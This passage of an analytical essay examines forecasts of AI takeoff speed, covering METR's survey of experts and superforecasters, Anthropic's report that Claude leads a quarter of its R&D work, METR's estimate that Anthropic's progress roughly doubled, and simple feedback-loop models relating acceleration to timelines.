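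Assuming that AI could do month-long research projects reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. That assumption looks like a much better crux than any in the 2023 study. But the forecasts will converge in this way only if AI reaches that level.

Other results would do less to bring the forecasts together. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters would learn much if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many respondents already expected this to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained far more doubtful.

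The survey also asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median forecasts were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. When respondents assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap did not close. For instance, doubling 0.4% adds less than half a percentage point, but doubling 20% adds 20 points.

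METR found that experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. This is the split Cotra described over how quickly AI would change the outside world. METR warns that some medians are fragile because individual answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

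### Claude's share of AI research

Forecasters got new evidence about automated AI research in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that its AI system, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90% of the company's research. Anthropic said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part the company measured.

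By the same reasoning as in Davidson's model, handing 26% of the tasks over to Claude completely would let people put about 1.35 times as much effort into each remaining task. The real speed-up could be smaller than this, because supervision takes time and experiments still have to wait for chips. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with most of the other tasks too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered AI's growing role in research and development a reason to slow down. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that he called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in an essay published a few days before those figures. The company's own report said AI systems had "begun to automate more of the process of building themselves".

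Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that new ideas are getting harder to find. Tom Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining.

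Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had drawn a more worrying conclusion from earlier data, that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. This does not strictly contradict Naam's estimate, since the feedback loop can be weak while people still do much of the work and become stronger after full automation. But Naam doubts that even full automation would be enough.

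Amodei can be right to want a slowdown even if AI progress never runs away, because AI that improves quickly at a steady rate could still outpace safety work. Even Naam expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November report was much better evidence. It found that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, though the doubling applies only to well-defined tasks. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining results from unreleased models and data on computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees.

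The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

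Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its models would be the better guide.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives further reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them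 up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

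People can also draw opposite answers to a yes-or-no question from the same estimate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold Anthropic set itself as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it had not reached this point. Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report that it had. If research sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how much of the doubling AI has to cause and on where the true figure lies in METR's wide range.

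### How strong the feedback is

A simple model shows how METR's result relates to Naam's estimate. Suppose other causes would produce progress at a pace of 1, and each unit of progress leads to a further *s* units because better AI speeds up research. The total pace settles at

pace = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

The loop becomes self-sustaining when *s* reaches 1. If today's loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, *s* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI makes progress 11–25% faster. The table shows what METR's figures would imply if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

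| Measured pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Implied *s* | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

METR's central estimate suggests a considerably stronger loop than Naam's does, but the low end of METR's range is consistent with his view. Naam's essay came out in September, when he could not have seen the data on unreleased models. He wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, that he could be wrong, and that everyone needed better data.

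This calculation cannot show that a takeoff has begun. The formula assumes that progress has settled at a new steady pace, so it gives an *s* below 1 for any measured speed-up, however large. If the loop were already self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising, and distinguishing that from a single jump to a faster pace takes several measurements over time. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that METR reviewed confidential evidence that the acceleration may be increasing, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

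Progress can also accelerate without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI's abilities and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A speed-up explained by a new method gives no particular reason to expect another.

### Resolved forecasts

Some earlier forecasts can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament that preceded the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached gold in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

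According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress, not just on the Olympiad. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. The experts came closer on the Olympiad, which is some reason to trust their short-term forecasts more. It is weaker evidence that they are right about extinction or takeoff, since both groups erred in the same direction.

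Forecasters have erred in both directions. In 2025, progress went at roughly two thirds of the pace that the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. In 2026, several well-informed people expected too little progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above his range, though the estimate is wide enough to include 1.3.

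Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if development continued at its current pace. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because he thought the companies' statements had justified a larger update months earlier. He suspected that some people were overreacting. How much a forecaster updates therefore depends partly on what they already believed and partly on how strong they think the new evidence is.

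It is harder to find people who explicitly changed the weights they give to takeoff scenarios. Neither the AI Futures Project's new date for a Superhuman AI Researcher nor Christiano's one-in-three estimate is a probability of fast takeoff. Some of the change has also been in mood. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take a decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying new coding tools, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His experience was a good reason to think better of coding agents, but he could not learn from it how quickly AI would improve after automating research.

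### Shorter timelines and takeoff speed

Evidence of faster progress can suggest that takeoff will start sooner without showing how long it will last. Suppose human-level AI was four years away at the old pace, and superintelligence another ten years after that. The pace then doubles, so human-level AI arrives after two years. The table shows three ways events could continue from there.

| Pace of progress after human-level AI | Time until human-level AI | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
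|---|---|---|
| Returns to normal | 2 years | 10 years |
| Stays at twice normal | 2 years | 5 years |
| Rises to four times normal, then doubles every six months | 2 years | 15 months |

All three cases look the same for the first two years. A doubling of the pace is equally likely in each, so seeing it should not change anyone's view of which case is most likely. Forecasters who favoured different rows would all move their dates for human-level AI two years earlier but would still disagree about takeoff speed. In the first row, the acceleration makes takeoff start sooner but does not shorten it.

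Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, gives a real example of this combination. Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. But he calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. He thinks that when there is far more AI talent than computing power, progress might fizzle out completely or "go vertical".

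He is also unsure how fast AI would spread. Once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives a 25% chance that it would actually be doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. So even if takeoff started faster within AI companies, it would still be unclear how soon the economy would change. The superforecasters and experts in METR's survey also continued to disagree widely about this.

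An early enough end date for takeoff limits how long it can last. If human-level AI does not exist yet and superintelligence arrives within twelve months, the time between them must be less than a year. Christiano's one-in-three forecast therefore implies at least a one-in-three chance that takeoff lasts under a year by this measure, if development continues at its current pace and people agree that human-level AI has not already arrived. A forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 does not limit the length of takeoff in this way.

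Forecasters could learn more about takeoff speed by watching what happens after each improvement in AI. If progress at Anthropic doubles in speed again without a matching increase in computing power, staff or new methods found by people, a strengthening feedback loop becomes much more likely. If progress stays at about twice the old pace while AI takes over most of the remaining research, Naam's view gains support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing within weeks. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.
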